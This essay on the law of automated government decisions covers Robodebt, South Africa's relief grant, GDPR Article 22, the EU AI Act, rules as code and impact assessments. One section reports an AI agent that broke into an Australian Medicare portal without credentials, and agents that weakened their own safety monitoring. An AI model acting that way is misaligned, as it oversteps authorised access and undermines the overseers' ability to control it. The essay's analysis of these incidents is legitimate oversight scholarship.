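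The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, three of which address the stage at which the warning disappeared. They would require every new policy proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law, to include any legal advice on that question when it goes to Cabinet, and to record whether the government's own solicitor agrees. The Commission also recommended legal advice on the whole chain of data exchanges between the tax and benefits agencies, and a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The government accepted all but one of the recommendations, some only in principle. In 2024 it replaced the appeals tribunal, revived a council that oversees the review of government decisions, and began consulting on the framework for automation.

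The Commonwealth Ombudsman describes a separate legal problem with how the benefits agency, later called Services Australia, had apportioned income under a section in force from 2003 to December 2020. From about March 2021, the Ombudsman's office received complaints about slow reviews. When the office investigated, Services Australia did not reveal that the legal problem was affecting the delays, and it offered a briefing only in January 2023.

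The cost of Robodebt has kept rising. A settlement in 2020 covered refunds of more than A$720 million on about 430,000 debts, and almost A$112 million in compensation. A court approved a further settlement in June 2026, bringing the government's cost above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people are due compensation. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported a plan to exempt the money from tax and from income tests, so that it would not reduce anyone's benefits. Parliament passed the bill for this plan in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

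### South Africa's social relief grant

Robodebt's method had no basis in law. South Africa's government had written its automated checks into regulations, and a court struck them down anyway.

The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as pandemic relief and now pays R370 a month, about US$23. Applicants must have less than R624 a month in income or financial support. The regulations let the social security agency, SASSA, check this by searching government databases and asking banks about applicants' accounts. If deposits in a month came to more than R624, the system rejected the application, even if the money was a loan, a gift or cash held for a relative.

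Two civil-society groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the regulations. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for them in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The judge held that "income" in the regulations means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular payments that a person has a legal right to receive. The bank check did not measure either of these. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on the tax, student-aid and unemployment-insurance records after they had stopped earning or studying. The judge called it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's records up to date.

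The order declared both kinds of check unconstitutional. It also required the agency to accept applications at its offices, allowed people to bring new evidence on appeal, and directed the government to plan for raising the grant and the income limit.

The government argued that any reasonable system has to guard public money against fraud and error, and that the bank check was the most reliable proof of a person's means at this scale. It said that a wider right of appeal, which it no longer opposed, could correct mistakes, and that ignoring irregular payments could raise the cost by as much as R60 billion a year. Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary, but found that these ones served to save money by keeping eligible people out. The government estimated that about 18.3 million people qualified, but had budgeted for 10.5 million.

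That finding about motive may be the easiest part of the judgment to attack. The Treasury accepted that the online process might reduce take-up, but denied that this was its purpose. Some of the figures are also weaker than they look. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes a drastic fall in successful applications to the digital process. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but the regulations that made applications online-only also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so software cannot explain the whole fall. The applicants' claim that the databases wrongly rejected 35% of eligible people rests on a 2021 study that inferred the rate from the age of the unemployment data and how often people changed jobs.

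The judge's reading of "income" does not depend on any of this. If that reading is right, the bank check tested for something that did not matter under the regulations, just as Robodebt's averages did. A court could accept that and still choose a narrower remedy. The applicants had proposed one as an alternative, under which the agency would disregard bank check results until it fixed the defects.

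Twala granted leave to appeal in March 2025 (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*), and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, counsel for the agency said that the system holds about 15 million people and that replacing the automated process with officials would bring "administrative paralysis". The Treasury now put the cost of the changes sought at R93 billion to R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rose. Several judges asked about people who could not afford a phone. According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the applicants told the court that the databases had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals failed. The 99% figure does not show that the original decisions were sound, because people appealing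 under the contested rules could not submit anything new.

The court had still not ruled by 25 November, when Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the case was delaying plans for a permanent replacement. About 8 million people receive the grant, and the agency has continued to check applicants' bank accounts each month.

### Solely automated decisions in Europe and Britain

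European data protection law adds a restriction that applies even when an agency has a power to decide. It originates in a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging someone's behaviour on the basis of automated processing alone. The current version, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person, such as refusing a benefit, or affect them in a similarly significant way. According to guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, the article still covers a decision if an official gives it only token approval.

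The authorities read Article 22 as a ban with exceptions (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*), though the European Commission has since tried to change this. An organisation may make a decision covered by Article 22 if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A bank can often use the contract exception. A benefits office has no contract with its claimants, and people who need the money are hardly free to refuse consent, so in practice it needs a law that authorises the automated decision and protects the people affected. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, need either explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest.

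An agency cannot always avoid these requirements by having software produce a score and leaving the decision to someone else. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people might have no useful remedy, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would say that it had made no decision.

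The same reasoning could apply to fraud scores in government. If officials in the invented benefits office suspended nearly all of the 5,000 claimants the model flags, the flag would probably count as the decision. If they examined each file and suspended only the 1,000 or so who had been overpaid, it probably would not. The office therefore cannot settle its legal position when it designs the system, because that position depends partly on how its staff use the scores.

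Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if safeguards are in place. Article 22A defines the terms, and Article 22B keeps tight limits on decisions that use sensitive data. Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows ministers to adjust the rules by regulation, including what counts as meaningful involvement.

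The change matters more to firms than to public bodies. A lender can now automate refusals that previously had to fit within an exception, but a public authority still needs a legal power to take the decision and must exercise any discretion properly. Decisions on disability benefits would usually also fall under the stricter rule, because they involve health data.

The safeguards in Article 22C do not cover decisions in which an official is meaningfully involved, even if software heavily influenced the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule can fill part of this gap. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, Britain's highest court held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the right legal question. In Huq's view, an authority that relies substantially on an AI recommendation must inquire into both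 the facts of the case and the system's suitability and reliability.

This would suit the Child Benefit exercise, since HMRC already knew that its travel data had flaws. But the duty is weak. Courts largely let the authority decide what to look into, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Huq thinks the test is flexible enough for courts to demand more when an authority relies heavily on AI. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts this, and suggests that courts should scrutinise decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights. Craig's approach would give claimants more protection, since an agency with a poor system can often point to some testing and say that its inquiries were reasonable.

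### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI according to what people use it for. It bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and these bans have applied since February 2025. It classes other uses as high-risk and allows them subject to duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. With some other systems, including chatbots, people must be told that they are dealing with AI. The Act places few requirements on most remaining systems.

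Many government systems fall into the high-risk class. An annex to the Act lists AI that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also lists some uses in policing, the courts, and migration and border control, including the examination of visa applications. A listed system can be exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. A risk score like the CNAF's does profile families, but the agency's lawyers could still argue that choosing whose file to check is different from assessing eligibility.

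These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, mainly because the technical standards that companies and agencies need to comply were late. For systems already in service, the 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply. As of December 2026, a European benefits agency can run a high-risk system without yet having to meet any of the high-risk duties, although the GDPR applies in full.

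Meeting those duties will not give an agency the power to automate. The Act's preamble states that classing a system as high-risk does not mean its use is lawful under other legislation. The Act's definition of AI also requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and the preamble excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Dividing a year's income by 26 and comparing a month's deposits with R624 are both such rules. If a European agency had run either scheme, the Act would probably not have applied, and claimants would have had to rely on Article 22 and ordinary benefits law.

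## Writing the legal rules into the system and limiting what it may do

An agency with the legal power to automate a decision still has to turn the law into instructions a computer can carry out. Legislators write for people, who can ask a colleague what a word means or set an unusual case aside. A programmer has to decide what the words mean and how to handle unusual cases before the first claim arrives, and may make some of these decisions without realizing it.

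### Translating a benefit rule

Suppose the invented benefits office pays an allowance to people who are out of work, under this rule: "A claimant may receive the allowance for no more than three months in any three years. A month in which the claimant was unfit for work does not count." A programmer's first draft might read:

```
months = this month + every month paid in the previous 35

if months > 3:   stop the allowance
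otherwise:       pay
```

The draft leaves out the second sentence. Suppose a claimant received the allowance from January to March, spent February in hospital and is looking for work again in April. The program counts four months and stops the allowance. Under the rule, February does not count, so April is only the third month and the office should pay.

An obvious repair is to stop the allowance only if the claimant is fit for work now. That gives the same wrong answer, because this claimant has recovered by April and the program still counts February. The exception concerns which months count, so the program has to look at each month separately:

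```
months  = this month + every month paid in the previous 35
fit     = those months with a record that the claimant was fit for work
unknown = those months with no record either way

if fit + unknown <= 3:    pay
otherwise, if fit <= 3:   pay, and ask the claimant about the unknown months
otherwise:                pay for now, and send the file to an official
```

This version still depends on choices that the rule leaves open. "Unfit for work" is vague, so the program needs a recorded fact to stand in for it. If that fact is a doctor's certificate, the office has narrowed the law to people whose doctor sent in the form. The program also has to handle missing data. If the hospital never told the office about February, the first draft in effect treats it as a month of good health, much as HMRC took a missing record of a return flight as a sign that a family had stayed abroad. The longer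 version keeps paying while the office asks, so the office will overpay some people.

Real rules are harder to write into code. The legal scholar Danielle Citron's 2008 article *Technological Due Process* describes a three-month limit on US food stamps for unemployed adults without children. At the time, the limit had six exceptions, which referred to further exceptions, and Citron thought programmers might be tempted to code the limit and leave out the exceptions.

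An online form can also change the law in practice. In 2005, applicants for public assistance in Florida had to choose their status from a menu on an online form. The menu had no option for relatives applying on a child's behalf, although state law entitled them to apply. The form was the only way to apply, and staff could not override it.

### Programmers as lawmakers

American agencies normally have to publish a draft of a new general rule and invite comments on it. When they decide an individual case, they have to give the person notice and a hearing. Citron argues that automated systems can bypass both procedures. A programmer who miscodes a rule changes it for everyone, without a draft or a comment period. A claimant who gets a hearing can dispute the facts of the case but cannot see the rule, and the hearing officer may assume that the computer is right. Hiring an expert to analyze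 the software would cost far more than most single claims are worth.

Citron's main example is Colorado's benefits system, which went live in September 2004. By April 2007, programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in any law. Another violated Colorado law by refusing food stamps to people with past drug problems. Other mistakes favoured claimants, such as giving food stamps to students who did not work the required 20 hours a week.

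The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% a year later, when the national rate was 5.5%. Some of that rise may reflect the usual problems of switching systems. The count of 900 is better evidence of mistranslation because it comes from the state's own notes on the rules it corrected. Citron points out that the errors might have stayed hidden if the system had failed less spectacularly.

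Officials also distort rules, and Citron acknowledges that front-line staff make up policy when the official policy is ambiguous or contradictory. But these habits vary from one official to another, while a miscoded rule affects every claimant it covers. An agency can also correct the code for everyone at once, which it can't do with habits, but only if somebody finds the mistake. The need to find such mistakes seems to me the strongest reason to publish coded rules.

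Translating rules into code can also influence what the rules are. Citron reports that in Massachusetts, IT specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

*The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) finds a similar gap in Britain. Government software puts policy into effect much as legislation does, but Parliament and the courts scrutinise it far less. Unlike most laws, which people can read, the code may be a supplier's secret or too complex for its own programmers to explain a particular decision. Consultation makes more sense for coding choices that change who gets paid or how much, such as the meaning of "unfit for work", than for every line of code, where it would be absurd.

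### Rules as code

Projects known as "rules as code" try to make the translation of law into code public. A government publishes the text of a law together with a version that computers can run, and ideally drafts the two together.

OpenFisca, an open-source project that began in France in 2011, represents tax and benefit rules as formulas and records the dates when each amount applies. A user can enter a household's details and calculate what it is owed under current rules or those of an earlier date. Analysts can also estimate what a reform would cost across a whole population.

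Catala is a programming language developed at Inria, France's computing research institute. Programmers write each piece of code directly beneath the passage of law it implements, so a lawyer and a programmer can check them together. In the first draft of the three-month rule, the second sentence would have had no code under it. Catala is also built around general rules and their exceptions. If two exceptions apply to the same case and nobody has ranked them, the program reports an error instead of picking one. When Catala's developers encoded the rules for French family benefits, they found a mistake in the official implementation.

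These tools can expose gaps, contradictions and faulty arithmetic, and an office can rerun a set of test cases, such as the claimant in hospital, after every change. But the tools cannot show that a reading of the law is correct or that the facts entered are true, so either one would have run Robodebt's averaging.

Legal rules written into a system are also not much help where the law calls for judgement. Florida's system left that judgement to an official, who interviewed the person by telephone to decide whether their hardship justified payments beyond the usual time limit. The official then entered the conclusion, and the program did the rest.

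### Limits while the system runs

Even a correct translation of the legal rules into code does not stop staff from using a system on the wrong people or with the wrong data. Software that accepted only specified data, for a specified purpose and period, would have blocked HMRC's unplanned five-year search. But restricting the data also removes context, so the office has to ask people for more information. A system without access to health records, for example, could not have found that one parent claiming Child Benefit missed her flight because she was in hospital.

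Access rights determine which staff and software accounts can read a file, change a payment or send a letter. If the account that runs the fraud model can only add a flag to a file, a fault in the model cannot by itself stop a payment. Limiting access also delays work, and staff who wait too often for permission may start to share accounts.

An office can also build fixed legal checks into the software that acts on a model's output. The payment software might block any suspension until the file shows a payroll check and a month's notice to the claimant. If the invented office spent half an hour checking each of its 5,000 flags, the work would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one official's time.

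Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that fixed rules also make a decision easier to reconstruct later. This is harder when a rule depends on a model's score. In Solozobov's example, a bank reviews payments that score 0.75 or more for fraud risk, and one that scores 0.72 goes through and proves fraudulent. The model may have scored it badly, or the threshold may have been wrong for that type of payment. To tell which, an investigator needs the score, the threshold and the reasons for choosing that threshold.

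Some systems are allowed to approve a claim automatically but never to refuse one. US schools match their pupils against lists of families on certain benefits and enrol those who match for free or cheaper lunches. A wrong match costs the school meals programme some money, while a missed child can still apply. This arrangement leaves every possible refusal to staff, but their review can become a formality, and a long wait for it can hurt claimants as much as a refusal. It also requires a strict definition of approval. Citron describes Medicaid systems that received a bill for twelve treatments, automatically paid for the usual ten, and so refused the other two without checking whether exceptional circumstances justified them.

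A threshold can halt a system when something looks wrong. HMRC could have paused its exercise once, say, a fifth of the first 500 suspensions it resolved had proved mistaken. But families needed time to reply, and HMRC would have kept stopping payments in the meantime. A weekly cap on suspensions works immediately because it does not depend on knowing who was eligible. Either threshold will sometimes halt legitimate work, and a senior official has to decide when to restart the system.

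These limits will not last if staff can quietly remove them, as HMRC's staff did with the payroll check. An office can require each change to pass its test cases and then get approval from a named official and a lawyer, and it can keep a record of what they approved. But slow approval also keeps bad rules in place. Colorado took a long time to correct some of its errors, and its staff entered fictitious data to work around them. Urgent corrections therefore need a faster approval process, at least when they restore money to claimants.

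### Agents that follow the law

A language model can read a statute without anyone first translating it into code. That avoids the step where Colorado went wrong, but the model may interpret the same words differently in two similar claims. For a calculation like the three-month rule, an office would do better to use fixed rules for the counting and the model for gathering facts and drafting letters.

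AI agents are harder to limit because they choose their own steps, and a designer cannot list every possible step in advance. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should place duties directly on AI agents and, in high-stakes settings such as government, require developers to design agents that obey a broad set of laws. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

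The case for building AI agents that refuse unlawful orders is strongest in government. An official who receives such an order may refuse out of conscience or fear of prosecution, but an agent built only to do what its user wants would carry it out. Suing afterwards is a weak substitute because legal immunities often protect the state and its officials. Access controls don't solve the problem either, because the manager who gives the order may hold every permission the system requires.

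O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, record the objections that more than forty scholars discussed in Cambridge. One is that somebody has to decide how the agent reads the law, including whether it follows a statute's words or its purpose. Another is that people resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support. A benefits agent that penalised every late form could make a rule far harsher than legislators expected when they left its enforcement to officials.

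*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) argues that an AI agent can run into problems whether it follows the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent trained on the letter may find an action that satisfies the wording but defeats the law's purpose. To follow the spirit, an agent needs the kind of moral and social judgement that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid by relying on law. The laws of different countries can also conflict.

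Existing law may not fit AI agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (January 2026) notes that concepts such as intent do not carry over easily to software, and predicts that some acts that are harmless when a person does them will be harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. For example, an official who telephones a claimant's employer is making an ordinary check, but an agent that contacted 100,000 employers in a day would not be.

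The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues partly answers this by arguing that law has courts to settle disagreements and morality has nothing comparable. But courts are slow. South Africa's dispute over what counts as "income" for the social relief grant was still undecided 22 months after the High Court's ruling, and an agent handling those claims would have had to apply one reading or the other every month.

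Letting the supplier choose how to read the law allows a private company to set public policy, while an agency that makes the choice itself can pick the reading that saves it money. Citron's argument about Colorado's code applies equally here, because an instruction that tells an agent what counts as income is a general rule. The agency should therefore publish it, invite comments and expect courts to review it.

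### The Medicare portal

Events in 2026 showed that instructions alone do not keep an agent within bounds. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the breach using emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body, then entered the portal without an account or password and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

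OpenAI's security team reviewed past runs and had documented the breach by 12 August, but did not email the agency responsible until 10 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response.

This was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case is weak evidence of how often a product a government might buy would do the same. But it does show that an agent given a lawful task may still use unlawful methods. The portal's access controls also failed, which is a reason to restrict the servers an agent can reach as well as the accounts it holds.

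According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. An agency that uses AI agents should therefore keep its legal checks and monitoring on separate systems that the agents have no permission to change.

In the invented office, an agent might read one claimant's file and draft a letter. Fixed software would then check the legal conditions, and an official would send the letter. This would save less time than letting an agent handle the whole claim, but this agent could not stop a payment or open the other 99,999 files.

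## Assessing a system before use and publishing what it does

An agency can limit only the harms it has thought of. HMRC expected its travel match to catch few eligible families, and no outside body was responsible for testing that estimate before the letters went out. An impact assessment is meant to make an agency identify possible harms and test its estimates of them before it uses a system. Canada's federal government has one of the most detailed versions, a questionnaire whose score determines which safeguards apply.

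### Canada's questionnaire

The rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Secretariat sets management policy for federal departments, and the directive covers any system that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official make one. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes scores and data matches that an official only looks at, so HMRC's travel match would count.

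The directive has large gaps, however. A statute exempts the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's child benefit, so a Canadian copy of the HMRC exercise would not need an assessment. The directive also excludes national security systems, systems from before April 2020 that have not been significantly modified, and software that only automates calculations or applies plain legal criteria, such as a minimum age. Officials could have described Robodebt's averaging as a calculation, although it replaced a judgement about whether someone had been overpaid.

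A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch to check that the answers match the system it built. It publishes the second version. It must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Under such a rule, HMRC's decision to drop the payroll check should have prompted a new assessment.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the scoring rules, last updated on 28 May 2026. The raw impact score comes from 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The mitigation score comes from another 41 questions about safeguards, worth up to 77 points. The department deducts 15% from the raw score only if the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level. Level I (hardly any impact)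 covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) anything above that.

According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Secretariat assigns points to each question based on how significant it judges that question to be relative to the others. A system that scores 60% therefore concerns the Secretariat more than one that scores 30%, but it is not necessarily twice as likely to harm anyone.

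### Scoring the invented office

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the questions. They include how serious the impact could be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone, and whether the department has checked for variables that stand in for protected characteristics, as a postcode can for ethnicity. The scoring guidance gives a maximum for each area but not the points for each answer, so the office's scores below are illustrative.

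| Risk area | Maximum | Office's score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 | Many claimants belong to disadvantaged groups |
| System | 17 | 7 | No manual alternative if it breaks down |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 | Some variables may stand in for protected characteristics |
| Decision | 8 | 3 | It concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 52 | 30 | A wrong flag could cost a household its income |
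| Data | 55 | 30 | Personal data from several sources |
| Total | 169 | 90 | |

A raw score of 90 is 53% of the maximum, which puts the model in Level III. If the office earns 50 mitigation points for having a decent log, an appeal process and a privacy assessment, it has 65% of the mitigation points available and gets no deduction.

The office then consults claimants' groups, publishes its bias tests and trains staff not to over-trust the flags, which brings it to 62 points. It can now deduct 15% of 90, leaving 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, so the model drops to Level II. With 61 points, the model would have stayed in Level III. The model is the same in each case and still wrongly flags 4,000 people.

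The level determines which duties apply. The next table lists duties from the version of the directive that took effect in April 2023, which the Secretariat has since amended. Guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) still requires at least one reviewer at Levels II and III.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
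| Notice that software is involved | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
| Who may take the final decision | Software | Software | A person | A person |
| Explanation | General, published | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

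When the office moves from Level III to Level II, it no longer needs a person to make the final decision or the head of the department to approve the system. Twelve points for consultation, publication and training could therefore allow the model to suspend payments on its own, if the law otherwise permitted that.

The deduction gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards that the directive does not strictly require, and a well-managed system probably needs less supervision than a badly managed one. But training staff to question flags is of little use if the deduction removes the requirement for staff to review those flags. The Secretariat could keep the incentive and avoid this result by letting mitigation points reduce some duties but using only the raw score to determine who makes the final decision.

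A department that does not know the answer to a question is also instructed to choose the option with the lowest score, which is harder to defend. An office that had never investigated what happens to wrongly flagged households could therefore score lower than one that had investigated and found serious harm. Giving unknown answers the highest score would encourage departments to find out.

### Europe and the United States

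The EU AI Act takes a different approach. Article 27 asks a public body for a written account of risks to fundamental rights and does not turn it into a score. Before first using most kinds of high-risk system, the body must set out:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they face
- how people will oversee the system
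- what the body will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The body sends the results to the national authority that enforces the Act, but doesn't have to wait for approval. It must also put a summary in an EU database, which is public except for entries on uses such as policing and migration. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the supplier. That saves work, but a supplier will not know, for example, that a particular office's payroll records are three months out of date. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, the duty to carry out an assessment does not apply to benefits agencies before December 2027.

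In the United States, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Its main safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce these safeguards. They must test a high-impact system before use and assess its purpose, data, likely effects and costs. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and an official must formally accept the risk.

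An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, but its chief AI officer can waive requirements. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver. Agencies also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but the memorandum does not require them to publish the assessments.

The invented office might fall outside the American safeguards if its officials examined every flagged file, because it could argue that the flag was only a reason to look. That argument would fail if the office suspended payments as soon as the model flagged someone. Canada's directive would apply in both cases. That seems better, because an office can drift from examining flagged files to suspending payments immediately without changing its software.

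### What a register entry should contain

A full assessment can run to 20 pages, and few claimants will read one. A register entry can be much shorter. It should tell a claimant what the system does and whom to contact, and give a lawyer or journalist enough to start asking questions. The invented office might publish this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To choose which claims officials check for serious overpayment. |
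| Legal basis | The office's statutory power to check claims. A flag alone is not grounds for stopping a payment. |
| Data | Claim history, reported earnings and payroll records. The model does not use health records or nationality. |
| Role in the decision | The model flags about 5,000 of 100,000 claimants. An official checks each file. Payments continue until the official has checked payroll records and the claimant has had a month to reply. |
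| Errors | Four in five flags are wrong. The model finds half of the claimants who are seriously overpaid, and wrongly flags about 4% of those who are not. |
| How the office measured them | Officials investigated every flagged claim and a random sample of the rest. |
| Contact | The head of claims checking, by telephone, post or email. Claimants can ask for their data and correct it. |
| Assessment | Level III, 90 of 169 points. The full answers and the expert's review are attached, with the date of the next review. |

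The errors field takes the most work to fill in and is also the one a manager may most want to leave out, since "four in five flags are wrong" makes a bad headline. But a claimant who has just received a letter needs to know the error rate, and so does the official who opens the file. Nothing in this entry would help a dishonest claimant avoid a flag, while publishing the source code carries more risk of that.

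### What governments publish

Canada released its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 institutions. They counted the answers in fixed fields, such as who developed each system, and coded the written descriptions, looking for what each entry disclosed about the algorithm, the administrative process around it and the judgement left to officials. One author did the first round of coding, and all four settled disagreements by discussion. They did not measure how often separate coders would have agreed, so the counts are firmer evidence than the findings about what the descriptions imply.

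About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and many are tools for translating, searching or summarising documents. About 21% use personal information, and 24% of entries do not specify what data the system uses. The entries tend to describe what a system can do and how much time it saves, but rarely explain how staff learn to use it, how staff should treat its output or how often it is wrong.

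An incomplete register entry may not matter much for a translation tool, but it matters more for Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Fuzzy Search draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry has almost nothing on how officers interpret a flag, so a traveller could not tell from it whether a flag means a second look at a passport or a compulsory search.

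Some systems are missing from the register, or at least not listed under a name outsiders would recognise. Chinook, a tool immigration officers have used since 2018 to condense visa files into simplified views, does not appear by name. Lawyers have complained that the refusals it produces are generic. The immigration department says that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and is not AI. That argument would be weaker if the register covered automated decision systems rather than AI, because what matters to an applicant is whether the tool affects what the officer reads.

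Das and colleagues cite a separate count by the Starling Centre at Western University, which found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. Some of those tools may be too old or otherwise outside the directive's scope, so the figure does not measure compliance with it. Still, someone looking up a Canadian government tool will usually not find an assessment.

Australia has no equivalent register, but its Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish the information they use in making decisions. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 agencies that have a legal power to automate decisions, to see whether a member of the public could find out with simple searches if an agency was using that power.

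Four agencies disclosed that they made automated decisions, nine mentioned such decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten did not mention them. None had published a policy on automation. Even the four that disclosed this, including the tax office and Services Australia, did not clearly explain how their systems worked in practice.

An agency may have a power and never use it, so these figures do not mean that 19 agencies were hiding something. The OAIC looked for outside evidence of use rather than asking the agencies. Its summary reports two agencies that were likely users and had not disclosed it, but its table of results shows three. One agency's website stated that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, but the agency was using software to calculate fees. This may be consistent with the statement, but a reader would not expect it.

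If an Australian agency fails to publish a rule or practice, it must not apply it to the disadvantage of someone who could lawfully have avoided that disadvantage by knowing about it. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner intends to state in its guidelines that agencies must publish information about automated decision-making. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will also require agencies to disclose in their privacy policies certain automated decisions that use personal information and significantly affect people.

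Britain has a template for publishing information about algorithmic tools used in government, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record opens with a short plain-language description of the tool. A longer part covers who owns the tool, how it fits into the decision, what data it uses, how people can appeal, and its risks and impact assessments. The standard applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, even when an official makes the final decision.

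Government policy has required central government departments to use the standard since 2024, but no statute does. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that they had published only 33 records by January 2025. The number has grown since. Departments can withhold details that would help people evade a fraud check. This is sometimes justified, but people wrongly flagged by these checks can lose their income.

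### Canada's visa triage

A published document may not answer the questions people have. Canada's system for sorting visitor visa applications from abroad is a good test because the immigration department published both its impact assessment and an expert review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with what applicants wrote on the discussion website Reddit.

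The system sorts applications by complexity and can automatically find that a straightforward applicant meets the eligibility rules. It cannot refuse anyone. An officer still screens every applicant for admissibility and makes the final decision. Officers do not see the sorting rules or the system's analysis, which should stop them from treating a "complex" file as a suspicious one. The reviewers described the model as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow. They suggested trying more complex models, but the department declined because those would be harder to explain.

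An auditor would learn a good deal from the assessment, but an applicant would not, because it gives few details about which characteristics make a file complex or how the sorting affects the wait. According to the assessment, the department has documented its bias testing, but much of that material is not public. Only nine of the 65 risk questions require a long written answer.

On Reddit, applicants tried to work out the criteria from each other's results. They compared bank balances and asked whether having an American visa would speed things up. One post described a friend who had reported C$1,500 for a four-hour stop in Canada on the way to Japan. The refusal letter cited insufficient finances. Others tracked processing times, and one reported that the official estimate had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused visas asked whether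 they should apply again before the birth.

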